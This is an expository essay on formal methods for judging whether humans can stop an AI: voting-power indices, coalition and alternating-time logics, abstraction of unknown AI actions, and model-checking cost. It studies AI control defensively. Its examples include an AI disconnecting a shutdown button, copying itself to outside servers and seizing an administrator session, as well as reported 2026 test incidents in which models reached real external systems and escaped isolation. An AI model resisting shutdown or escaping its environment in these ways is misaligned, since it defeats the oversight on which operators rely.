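If ten people must all press the same one of two buttons to stop an AI, and each chooses at random without talking to the others, they have one chance in 512 of succeeding. Coalition logic still counts them as able to stop the AI, just as it does two people who share a plan. It also doesn't distinguish degrees of inability. In the shutdown game, neither H1 nor the AI can force *off* alone, but H1 needs only H2's help, whereas the AI's help makes no difference to any coalition. Voting theorists have devised scores for how often a member makes a difference to a coalition, and logicians have added degrees and probabilities to ability.

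### Two indices of voting power

Suppose that a proposal passes exactly when the people who vote for it form a winning coalition. A *swing* for voter i is a losing coalition that becomes winning when i joins it. With n voters, there are 2^(n−1) coalitions that leave i out. The *Penrose–Banzhaf measure* is the fraction of these that are swings:

PB(i) = (number of swings for i) / 2^(n−1)

PB(i) is the probability that i's vote decides the result if every other voter chooses by tossing a fair coin. As Felsenthal and Machover (2003) recount in *A Priori Voting Power*, Lionel Penrose proposed the measure in 1946, and the American jurist John Banzhaf independently reinvented much of it in 1965.

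Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, had meanwhile taken another approach from game theory. Their index adds up the same swings with different weights, where s is the number of members in the swing coalition:

SS(i) = sum of s!(n − s − 1)!/n! over all swings for i

SS(i) is the probability that i's arrival makes a coalition winning when all the voters join it one by one in random order. Napel (2017) explains in *Voting Power* that this position in the order might matter because, if the keenest supporters join first, the voter who completes the majority is the least keen of those needed and can hold out for concessions. The Shapley–Shubik scores of all voters add up to 1, but Penrose–Banzhaf scores usually don't.

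In the 1958 Council of the European Economic Community, Commission proposals needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg has no swings under this rule, so we can leave it out and count the 16 coalitions that each of the other five states might join. France has a swing when the others in the coalition have between 8 and 11 votes. This happens in three coalitions that contain both Germany and Italy (those two alone, with Belgium, or with the Netherlands) and in two that contain Belgium, the Netherlands and either Germany or Italy, so France has five swings. Belgium has three swings, one for each coalition of the Netherlands and two large states.

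| State | Votes | Swings | Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 4 each | 5 each | 5/16 | 7/30 |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 2 each | 3 each | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

France has twice Belgium's votes but less than twice its power on either index. Luxembourg has a vote but no power, although under random voting the result would still match its wishes half the time. Penrose's measure removes this element of luck by taking 2r − 1, where r is the probability that the result matches a voter's wishes.

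Luxembourg's voting power depended on the exact rule. Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, points out that decisions without a Commission proposal also needed the approval of four states. Under this rule, France, Germany and Italy had enough votes but needed a fourth country, which gave Luxembourg one swing out of 32.

### From votes to abilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses Luxembourg's irrelevance in terms of effectivity, which means that adding Luxembourg to a coalition never changes what the coalition can force. Conversely, we can turn any ability formula into a voting game. We fix a state and an outcome φ, and call a coalition C winning when ⟨C⟩φ is true. Coalitions keep their powers when they gain members, so a winning coalition stays winning as it grows. If φ is neither inevitable nor impossible, the empty coalition loses and the coalition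 of all agents wins, as in an ordinary vote.

In the state *run*, a coalition wins for "off next" if it contains both humans. It wins for "cut next" if it contains the AI and at least one human. Each agent could join four coalitions of the others, which gives these scores:

| Outcome | Index | H1 | H2 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off next | Penrose–Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| off next | Shapley–Shubik | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
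| cut next | Penrose–Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| cut next | Shapley–Shubik | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

For "cut next", the AI has a swing when it joins H1, H2 or both, but not when it acts alone, because both humans may press. H1 has a swing only when joining the AI alone, because the AI and H2 can already enforce "cut next" without H1.

These scores mean something slightly different from scores in a vote. They measure how often an agent's joining a coalition makes the coalition able to force φ, not how likely the agent is to decide whether φ comes about. The difference arises because a proposal fails when a losing coalition votes for it and everyone else votes against it, whereas φ may come about even when a coalition cannot force it.

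A score for one state and one outcome can also fail to show that people are about to lose an option. The AI scores 0 for "off next", yet if either human waits, it can disconnect the button and end the humans' ability to stop it. Once the world is in *cut*, everyone scores 0 for "off next" because nobody can bring it about. Everyone also scores 0 once the AI is off, because *off* is then inevitable. The scores are therefore the same whether the AI has stopped or can no longer be stopped. To detect the danger in advance, we have to score the loss of the option, ¬⟨H⟩off, as a separate outcome. This formula is true only in *cut*, so the AI's Penrose–Banzhaf score for it is 3/4.

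### Are all coalitions equally likely?

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives every coalition the same weight. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested this assumption on American and European elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004) and rejected it. If people voted at random, the chance of casting a decisive vote would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. In an electorate a hundred times larger, the chance would then be ten times smaller, but in the data it was about a hundred times smaller.

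Felsenthal and Machover had already answered earlier critics who found the measure's assumptions about voters unrealistic. In their view, its main purpose is to isolate the power that the rules alone give each voter, not to describe how people actually vote. They compare this to equality before the law, which is a fact about the rules and doesn't make people equally successful. They add that random voting is the best available assumption for the distant future, since nobody knows what the issues or alliances will be. Some philosophers reject the principle that possibilities should be treated as equally likely when there is no information to distinguish them. Felsenthal and Machover answer that the principle leads to contradictions when there are infinitely many possibilities, but not with a finite list of ways to vote.

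*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment that supports the indices under controlled conditions. Participants bargained in supervised online chat rooms designed to leave vote trading as the main political force. Two standard indices reflected the power of blocks of votes, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. This finding is compatible with the election results because the experiment was designed to exclude much of what makes real voters differ from coin tosses.

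*Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) proposes giving less weight to coalitions that are unlikely to form. That makes sense for parties that have to agree on a bill, but it could mislead in the shutdown game, where every coalition that can force *cut* includes the AI and a human. Even if no human would side with the AI, these coalitions aren't unrealistic, because *cut* only requires a human to wait at the wrong moment.

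Equal weights can also mislead, because an AI can choose its helpers. If it needs one human to wait, it can target whichever is easier to persuade. The defence of the indices as measures of constitutional fairness is convincing, but an average over coalitions doesn't measure safety against an opponent who can choose among them.

### What the rules leave out

Political scientists have also objected that the indices ignore preferences and the way institutions work. In the European Union, for example, the Commission drafts proposals and governments often negotiate until they reach a consensus. Felsenthal and Machover agree that the indices don't measure anyone's actual influence on a known issue. They see the indices as a benchmark for judging how much alliances, diplomacy and shared interests add to the power that the formal rules give.

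Luxembourg illustrates how much mediation and bloc voting can add to a state's power. Mayer describes how its prime minister, Pierre Werner, mediated when France boycotted the Council in 1965 and 1966. Mayer also considers Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voting as a bloc. If each has one vote within the bloc and the majority decides its position, Luxembourg's vote is decisive when the other two disagree, which has probability 1/2. The bloc has five votes in the Council and decides the result when exactly two of the three large states vote yes, which has probability 3/8. Luxembourg's power therefore rises from 0 to 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, the same as Belgium had on its own, without any change to the treaty.

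The calculation also shows that the scores depend heavily on whom we count as a separate agent. If several copies of an AI always act alike, we should count them as a single player with their combined powers, because treating them as independent voters gives the wrong scores.

### When the two indices disagree

Napel notes that the two indices never rank voters in opposite orders when a rule can be expressed with weights and a quota, but they can under more complicated rules. One of Napel's examples has the same structure as a rule under which an AI stops only if at least two of four engineers agree and a board approves. The board's chair has two votes, its three ordinary members have one each, and approval takes three votes.

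| Person | Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.188 | 0.093 |
| ordinary board member | 0.172 | 0.105 |

The engineer is more powerful on the first index and the board member on the second. Felsenthal and Machover explain such disagreements by distinguishing two ideas of power. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure concerns a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, while the Shapley–Shubik index estimates the voter's share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. Felsenthal and Machover cite the sociologist James Coleman, who objected in 1971 that the usual question is whether a group will take some action, not how its members will divide a prize. Shutting down an AI is normally a question of whether to act, so the Penrose–Banzhaf measure fits it better.

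Even that measure combines two powers that matter differently for safety. Coleman separated the power to initiate an action, which is the probability that a voter could have reversed the result given that the proposal failed, from the power to prevent one, which is the same probability given that it passed. For three people with shutdown keys, the results are:

| Keys needed | Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Power to initiate | Power to prevent |
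|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/7 |
| any two | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1 |

The Shapley–Shubik index gives the same scores under all three rules. Shutdown is easy when one key is enough, while any one person can prevent it when all three are necessary. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives these two rules the same score, but Coleman's pair of numbers distinguishes them.

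### Degrees of effectivity

Instead of scoring agents, *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* grades outcomes. Let f give each outcome a grade from 0 to 1 on a scale with finitely many equal steps. The degree to which C is effective for f is the worst grade that C may end up with if it chooses its best joint action:

E(C, f) = max over C's joint actions of (min over the others' joint actions of f(outcome))

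If the only grades are 0 and 1, this is ordinary alpha-effectivity.

Suppose people in the shutdown game grade *run* as 1, *off* as 1/2 and *cut* as 0, because they would like the AI to keep working. The humans can guarantee 1/2 by both pressing, and any other choice risks *cut*, so their degree is 1/2. The AI's degree is also 1/2, because if it works, the next state is *run* or *off*. The AI and one human together have degree 1, because they can guarantee *run* if the AI works and that human waits.

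The humans' degree of 1/2 means that they can guarantee an outcome no worse than *off*, not that they succeed half the time. In general, C's degree is at least d exactly when C can force the outcome to have a grade of at least d, so the number summarizes a series of yes-or-no abilities. It also depends on the grades. Regrading *off* as 9/10, for example, would raise the humans' degree to 9/10 without changing what they can do. The paper doesn't require any particular interpretation of the degrees.

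Degrees also combine differently from probabilities. Suppose two coalitions have no members in common, and one can secure f to degree 0.8 while the other can secure g to degree 0.6. Together they can secure both to at least degree 0.6. If these numbers were guaranteed probabilities of two events, the coalitions could guarantee only a 0.4 probability that both happen, because the failures might never coincide.

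### Guaranteed probabilities

Probabilistic ATL adds a probability threshold to the strategic operator. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥d ψ means that C has a strategy, possibly a randomised one, under which ψ holds with probability at least d whatever strategies the other agents use. We can measure C's power over ψ by the highest probability of ψ that C can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing. For the humans in one round of the two-server game, this is the minimax value, 1/2.

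The model assigns probabilities to chance events and lets coalition members randomise their own choices, but it does not require an estimate of how likely the AI is to resist. Suppose a joint press of the shutdown button stops the AI with probability 0.9 and otherwise has no effect. The humans can then guarantee *off* in the next state with probability 0.9. Standard ATL ignores these probabilities, so it implies only that the humans cannot force *off*.

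Pressing the button again helps only if it still works. In the original game, the AI can disconnect the button during the first attempt, so 0.9 is also the highest probability with which the humans can guarantee that the AI ever stops. If the AI cannot disconnect the button and each attempt fails independently, the humans can stop the AI within three rounds with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999.

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* applies the logic to Perun, a rocket that carries scientific experiments to the edge of space. Wind and inaccurate sensors make its path uncertain, and it may have to cut its engine to avoid landing in a prohibited area. A typical question is whether the control system can guarantee, with at least a given probability, that the rocket stays within safe bounds. In one version of the semantics, a strategy must meet that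 threshold from every state the coalition cannot distinguish from the actual one.

A threshold can also be an upper limit. The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩≤0.001 F breach means that the humans can keep the probability of a breach to at most 0.1 percent, whatever the AI does. A safety threshold needs this form, with a deadline added where the time of failure matters. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) adds guarantees about long-run averages to ATL, which are useful for requirements like steady deliveries by warehouse robots. Such a guarantee would be a poor substitute for a safety threshold, because events in any finite initial period do not affect a long-run average. An AI could ignore its operators for a year and still meet the guarantee if it obeyed them ever after.

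Suppose each of the three people with keys is reachable with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the AI cannot interfere. A shutdown succeeds with probability 0.999 if one key is enough, 0.972 if it takes two, and 0.729 if it takes all three. Unlike voting indices, these probabilities can be compared with a safety threshold, but they depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If a network failure cuts off all three people 2 percent of the time, no rule can achieve more than 0.98. If the AI can cause the network failure itself, the failure is one of its actions rather than a matter of chance, and the probability of shutdown that the humans can guarantee falls to 0.

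## Modelling an AI whose possible actions are not all known

A concurrent game structure lists every action that every agent has in every state, and a proof that the humans can force φ covers only the AI actions on that list. For a lift or a railway gate, engineers can take the list from the design. A capable AI is useful partly because it finds methods its developers did not think of, so the list of its actions is the least reliable part of the model.

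Overlooking a human action does no harm to a guarantee, because the humans can still use the action that the proof relies on. Overlooking an AI action leaves a column out of the table, and one bad outcome in that column can destroy the guarantee. Suppose the AI in the shutdown game has a third action, which starts a copy of it on an outside server:

| H1 and H2 | A works | A disconnects | A copies itself |
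|---|---|---|---|
| press, press | off | off | only the copy runs |
| any other choice | run | cut | original and copy run |

No row contains only *off*, so ⟨H⟩off is now false, although the button works as before. The earlier proof is still correct, but it applies to a different game. Working with a set of plausible AI policies doesn't help, because the modeller selects them from strategies that use only listed actions.

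### Tests that were connected to the internet

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic discovered unlisted actions in its own safety tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find information hidden in a fictional computer network. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that ran the test environments, knew about it. A review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

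The designers had in mind a game in which every action led to a state inside the exercise, but the model could also contact an outside system. *A minimal coalition logic* counts an action as available if it has a possible outcome, even if the agent doesn't know about it, doesn't want to perform it or would break the law by doing so. Telling a model that it has no internet access therefore doesn't remove any of its available actions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording is an instruction about the model's policy, and only isolating the machines removes outside contact from the actions available in the game.

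The models' policies mattered too. One model recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Another stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and biased towards believing they were in a simulation. If the connection had been closed, though, the same dispositions would not have harmed anyone outside the test.

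Testing the connection would have revealed Anthropic's missing action. OpenAI disclosed a harder case on 21 July. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. No inventory of known actions could have included this escape, so a model of such a system has to cover actions that its designers haven't imagined.

### Describing effects instead of actions

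One way to do this is to leave out the AI's actions. Coalition logic evaluates ⟨C⟩φ from an effectivity function, so a modeller can state directly what each coalition can force. To justify saying that the humans can force *off*, the modeller might argue that pressing both buttons cuts the power to the only computers on which the AI runs, and that no software runs without power. This argument covers every way of tampering with the software, including ways nobody has thought of. In the table, a new AI action does not change what the humans can force if its outcome in each row is already in that row. Copying does change what they can force, because it adds new outcomes.

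The argument fails if its premise is false, for example because the AI also runs on a computer that the operators have forgotten. The list of outcomes may also be incomplete. If it contains no state in which outside systems are affected, an effectivity function cannot express the AI's power to affect them. Checking that the function is playable (or truly playable, if there are infinitely many outcomes) shows that some game gives the coalitions these powers, but the actual system may be a different game.

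A modeller can reduce the second risk by adding a state called *other* for everything the description leaves out. To show that the humans can force *off*, the modeller then has to explain why pressing both buttons rules out *other*. This requirement is demanding, but a modeller who claims that the humans have this control should have to justify the claim.

### Giving the AI too many moves and the humans too few

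A modeller who wants to keep explicit actions can deliberately overstate what the AI can do and understate what the humans can do. Let each real state s correspond to a model state h(s), which may stand for many real states at once. We need three conditions:

1. The states s and h(s) agree on the atomic sentences that appear in the goal.
2. For every joint action a that the humans have in h(s), they have a real joint action a′ in s that carries it out.
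3. Whatever the AI really does while the humans perform a′, the next real state t corresponds to a model state h(t) that the model's AI can bring about while the humans perform a.

Suppose that ⟨⟨H⟩⟩Fφ is true in h(s), so that the humans have a strategy in the model that reaches φ on every path. In the real system, they can find the model state that corresponds to the present one and perform the real counterpart of the action the strategy prescribes there. By condition 3, the next real state corresponds to one that the strategy allows in the model. The same holds at every later step, so every real path corresponds to a model path that the strategy allows. That model path reaches φ, and by condition 1 the real path does too. The humans can therefore force φ in reality. The same argument works for G and U. It requires the effects of the AI's real actions to stay within what the model permits,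 but it doesn't require a list of those actions.

If the humans fail in such a model, we learn nothing about the real system. The model's AI may copy itself in one round when the real AI would need a day, or the modeller may have left out a human action that would have prevented this. In the extreme case, a model in which the AI can bring about any state at any time satisfies condition 3 whatever the real AI is like, but the humans can't force anything worthwhile in it.

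The argument also covers only formulas that attribute abilities to the humans. De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan point out in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* that one-sided approximations of this kind are unsound for arbitrary nested formulas. The permanent option, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, is an example, because the humans' own mistakes can make it false. If the modeller leaves out a human action that disconnects the button, the formula may be true in the model and false in reality.

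*An abstraction-refinement framework for multi-agent systems* (Ball and Kupferman, 2006) gives every agent two sets of transitions, one that overstates its power and one that understates it. To prove that a coalition can force something, we use the understated set for each member and the overstated set for everyone else, and we swap them to prove that it can't. If neither proof succeeds, the answer is "unknown".

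For example, suppose the humans can certainly press the button or wait, and the AI can certainly work or disconnect the button. The AI might also be able to copy itself, and the humans might be able to block the network while they press or wait, which would prevent copying.

| Can the humans force this in the next step? | Low estimate for humans, high for AI | High estimate for humans, low for AI | Answer |
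|---|---|---|---|
| the original has stopped | yes | yes | true |
| the original has stopped and there is no copy | no | yes | unknown |
| the AI runs and the button works | no | no | false |

The last answer is "false" because blocking the network would not keep the AI from disconnecting the button. For turn-based games, de Alfaro and colleagues show that when the answer is "unknown", the first player may win under one way of filling in the details and the second player may win under another.

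When the result is "unknown", the next step is to refine the model. Ball and Kupferman propose a procedure for this, and Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone, in *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*, extend the three-valued approach to agents with incomplete information and perfect memory. *Agent-based Abstractions* shows how to construct a finite abstraction directly from a system with infinitely many states, which suits an AI with an open-ended range of actions. An engineer can refine a model of ordinary software by examining the code, but finding out whether an AI can copy itself may take an experiment, and its failure to do so in the experiment is weak evidence that it can't.

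### Dropping three assumptions

In *A minimal coalition logic*, Li and Ju drop the three assumptions of coalition logic that they question, and with them three axioms:

| Assumption | How an AI system can violate it | Axiom that goes |
|---|---|---|
| there is always an action | a test run ends for good when the AI stops | ⟨C⟩⊤ |
| choices never exclude each other | an operator and an AI compete for the only administrator session | (⟨C⟩φ ∧ ⟨D⟩ψ) → ⟨C ∪ D⟩(φ ∧ ψ), if C and D have no members in common |
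| each joint action has one result | an AI picks its output at random | ⟨C⟩(φ ∨ ψ) → (⟨C⟩φ ∨ ⟨N⟩ψ) |

The last axiom comes from an alternative list of axioms for coalition logic, where it replaces N-maximality. It depends on each joint action having a single result. Suppose C has an action that forces "φ or ψ" but doesn't force φ. Then some joint action that includes it can lead to a state where φ is false and ψ is therefore true. If that state is the joint action's only possible result, all the agents together can force ψ, but if there are others, they may be unable to.

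In a test run that has ended, no coalition can force anything, because there is no next state. This avoids the odd result that everyone can "force" *off* once the AI has stopped. But if the humans carry on after the AI stops, the AI still needs an idle action. In these models an agent's action is available only as part of some joint action of all the agents, so either every agent has an action or none does.

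Dropping the second assumption has a more serious effect on safety claims. Suppose an operator can stop an AI by opening the administrator session, and the AI can keep itself running by opening it first:

| Operator | AI opens the session | AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| opens the session | impossible | stopped |
| waits | running | running |

The operator's first row contains only "stopped", so the formula "the operator can force a stop" is true in minimal coalition logic. The AI's first column contains only "running", so "the AI can force itself to keep running" is also true. These formulas would contradict each other in ordinary coalition logic, but both can be true in minimal coalition logic because it counts an action as available if the agent could perform it given suitable choices by the others. So even when ⟨H⟩off is true in this logic, an AI that can take the session may still prevent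 the stop.

Redescribing the operator's action as *trying* to open the session removes the problem, as it did for the shutdown button. Li and Ju object that people can always try, so every joint action becomes available and the notion of availability becomes trivial. They add that if two people both try to sit on one chair, the result isn't fixed. These are reasonable objections to an analysis of what people mean by "available". But for a safety claim, it is better to describe actions as attempts, because this correctly shows what the AI can block.

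The third assumption is the most useful one to drop when some of the AI's actions are unknown. As *A minimal coalition logic* notes, modellers may not know exactly who is acting. Without the assumption, a joint action can have several possible results, which can represent interference by anything outside the model. ⟨C⟩φ then requires φ to hold in all of these results. A modeller can drop this assumption and keep the other two. *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (Li and Ju, 2024) gives complete axiom systems for all eight combinations of the three.

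### When the AI can start copies

All the models so far have a fixed set of agents, but an AI may start copies of itself. *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2019) presents a variant of ATL for systems in which agents can join and leave at any time. Its formulas express what a coalition of controllable agents can achieve against the uncontrollable ones. The basic framework treats all agents as interchangeable, but the paper also describes how to add several types, each with its own rules. The AI's operators and its copies could be two such types.

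Suppose k operators face n copies of an AI. In each round, every operator can shut down one copy, and then every surviving copy starts one more. If n is greater than k, the next round begins with 2(n − k) copies, which is fewer than n exactly when n is less than 2k. Five operators can therefore eliminate nine copies, reducing the number from 9 to 8, 6, 2 and then 0. They can hold ten copies at ten forever, but if there are eleven, the number grows every round. So the claim "five operators can stop this AI" may become false within a day, even though neither the operators nor their equipment have changed.

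Whether a claim about human ability holds depends on how many copies there are and how fast they multiply, not on whether we treat them as separate opponents or as one opponent with all their actions. The humans' strategy must work against every combination of those actions either way. We can't learn the number of copies or their growth rate from a model that fixes the number, and even the calculation above assumes that a copy can start only one more per round.

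### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Each of these methods needs a premise about the limits of what the AI can do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making such premises explicit. Its approach combines a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects, and a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability that the AI violates the specification. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overstate them, for the same reason that a model of the AI should include too many moves rather than too few. The guarantee can be narrower than one in ATL, because it may concern one particular AI system rather than everything that an AI with certain actions could do.

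Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that tests alone cannot support high confidence. Testers can miss failures. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Test results also carry over only to similar conditions. An AI that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and powerful AI will create new conditions. They compare AI testing with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

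In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that anyone who uses a world model still has to show that it matches the world. He would rather examine the possible threats directly. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not physical ones. Engineers verified that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain internal faults, but this proved nothing about whether the craft would land safely. Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. In 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body for years.

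A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that Dickson was arguing against a stronger claim than the one proposed, since the proposals included narrower goals, such as AI hardware with a remote kill switch. The reply is convincing for shutdown, because showing that a switch cuts the power to a building doesn't require a model of the human body. It is less convincing where people are part of the mechanism. Another commenter, responding to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how one could soundly overestimate an AI's effects on human psychology. The safe answer is again to count anyone the AI can reach as an opponent of the human coalition.

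The 2026 incidents support part of each side's case. A verifier using a world model in which the test machines had no outside connection could have proved that the exercises would affect nobody else, but the proof would have been worthless because the machines were connected. An explicit model would still have listed the lack of a connection as a premise, and it is much easier to test for a connection than to predict what an AI would do with one. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to search for actions missing from the model by having the AI look for ways out beforehand, under supervision and without internet access.

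Anthropic also added an automatic monitor to its own tests. If an AI tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks it, ends the task and alerts a human. Such a monitor can limit the damage when a premise turns out to be false, provided it doesn't depend on the AI's own account of events. Another set of monitors that Anthropic tried, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, missed one of the incidents because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

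## What can be checked by machine, and at what cost

Even if a model lists everything an AI can do, someone still has to work out what the humans can force in it. We can do this by hand for the shutdown game, but larger systems need a computer. Depending on the logic and the question, the computation can be easy, too slow to be practical, or impossible.

Model checking evaluates a formula in a given model. A separate problem, *satisfiability*, is whether any model makes the formula true. Suppose a hospital requires that its staff can stop an AI immediately, and that the AI can keep itself running while a patient depends on it. A satisfiability check would show that no system can meet both requirements when there is such a patient, so the hospital has to change them before it builds anything. Even if the requirements are consistent, engineers still need model checking to find out whether the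 system they built meets them.

### From linear time to undecidable

Computer scientists classify problems by how much time or memory an algorithm needs to solve them in the worst case as the input grows. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE allows a polynomial amount of memory. 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n). For n = 5 this is about 4 billion steps, and for n = 6 about 18 billion billion. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

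| Problem | Difficulty | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| satisfiability in coalition logic | PSPACE-complete | needs only moderate memory, but known methods can take exponential time |
| checking coalition logic or ATL | P-complete, in linear time | the algorithm visits each transition at most once for each part of the formula |
| checking ATL* | 2EXPTIME-complete | the program that tracks progress towards a compound goal can be enormous |
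| checking strategy logic | non-elementary | no fixed number of stacked exponentials limits the time |
| checking ATL with hidden information and no memory | Δ₂P-complete | takes polynomial time if the algorithm gets instant answers to NP problems |
| checking ATL with hidden information and perfect memory | undecidable | no algorithm gives the right answer in every case |

Pauly proved the satisfiability result. *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Penczek) collects the results on checking coalition logic, ATL and ATL*, and *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) lists the one for strategy logic.

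The time needed to check an ATL* formula grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, but formulas are usually short. Alur and colleagues show that for a fixed formula, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Strategy logic has a fragment that is no harder to check than ATL*, but it allows only one goal for each choice of strategies. A single plan that protects the button from every AI and also lets a cooperative AI keep working has two goals, so it falls outside this fragment.

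Fairness assumptions can also make checking harder. Alur and colleagues prove that checking ATL remains polynomial with weak fairness constraints but becomes PSPACE-complete with strong ones, such as the one needed to guarantee the train's entry.

The undecidability proof uses two agents who each see only part of what is happening. Together they must write out the successive steps of a computation, and they can avoid an error forever if and only if the computation never halts. A model checker that always gave the right answer could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

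The problem becomes decidable, though still EXPTIME-complete, if each coalition has only one member. Jamroga and Penczek add that it is decidable if coalition members can communicate without restriction. The undecidability therefore comes from groups whose members know different things, remember them and cannot freely share them. Giving operators a reliable way to communicate makes them more capable and makes it possible to check what they can do.

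### Why "linear" misleads

The time for checking ATL is linear in the number of transitions, but the number of transitions grows exponentially with the number of components. The shutdown game has three states and ten transitions. Suppose a company runs n such systems side by side, each with its own AI and its own two operators. The combined model has 3ⁿ states and 10ⁿ transitions:

| Systems | States | Transitions | Time at a billion transitions per second |
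|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 billionths of a second |
| 10 | 59,049 | 10 billion | 10 seconds |
| 15 | 14 million | 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 10²⁰ | 3,170 years |

Engineers describe such a system component by component, so the description grows only in proportion to the number of components. Model checking ATL is EXPTIME-complete in the length of this description.

Surprisingly, the problem is easier by this measure when information is hidden from the agents, and only PSPACE-complete if they also have no memory. Jamroga and Penczek explain that an agent who sees only its own component has far fewer strategies to choose from than one who sees the whole system and can react differently to each of its states.

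Model checkers reduce the state explosion by working with whole sets of states instead of visiting states one at a time. Many store each set as a *binary decision diagram*, a compact chart of yes-or-no questions that determine whether a state belongs to the set. For example, a set might contain every state in which both operators are pressing in at least one of twenty pairs. If the questions go pair by pair, the diagram needs 40 nodes. If they cover one member of every pair and then all the others, it needs about two million. Whether a tool can handle a system may therefore depend on how well the questions are ordered.

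### What current tools can handle

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli released ATL*AS, the first model checker built specifically for ATL*, in October 2025. They tested it on an ordinary desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. One version allows infinite paths, as in standard ATL*, and the other requires every path to end after finitely many steps.

For infinite paths, they compared it with a version of MCMAS, an established family of model checkers for systems with many agents. This version handles the one-goal fragment of strategy logic, which includes ATL*. The test used processes competing for a shared resource, and the formula required each process to have a strategy ensuring that whenever it waits, it eventually stops waiting.

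| Processes | States | ATL*AS | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | 49 | 3 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 113 | 7 seconds | 72 minutes |
| 6 | 257 | 21 seconds | 17 hours |

ATL*AS was about 2,800 times faster with six processes, but the model still had only 257 states. These times don't apply to plain ATL formulas such as the permanent option, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, which need only the simpler algorithm that works backwards from the goal.

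Finite paths allow much larger models. In a test where agents had to bring a counter to its maximum, ATL*AS used decision diagrams to check more than three million states in under an hour and a half. When it listed the states individually, checking nearly 500,000 took over 27 hours. The length of the formula was a tighter limit than the number of states. With about 1,000 states and a list of goals to reach in order, the time grew steadily up to 11 goals and exponentially from 12. At 19 goals, the programs that translate the formula ran out of resources. Because this version of the tool uses finite paths, it suits checking shutdown by a deadline but not a shutdown option that must last indefinitely.

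The most realistic test was a simulated cyberattack on five servers with two defenders, in which ATL*AS checked models of over a million states in less than an hour. It also found the smallest budget that let the defenders guarantee a server was secure after ten steps. This was 10, 12 or 14 units, depending on the rule they used to judge how suspicious a server was.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The formula requires the server to be uncompromised "from some point on, always", which on a finite path means only that it is uncompromised at the end. An attacker could steal the data in step three and be evicted in step nine without violating the formula.

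The defenders in this scenario were also meant to have incomplete information. Checking what such agents can enforce is undecidable if they have perfect memory, so Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli used an approximation that limited the defenders' actions according to what the defenders had observed. But the defenders' choice among those actions could still depend on facts they had not observed, so the model may overstate what they can guarantee.

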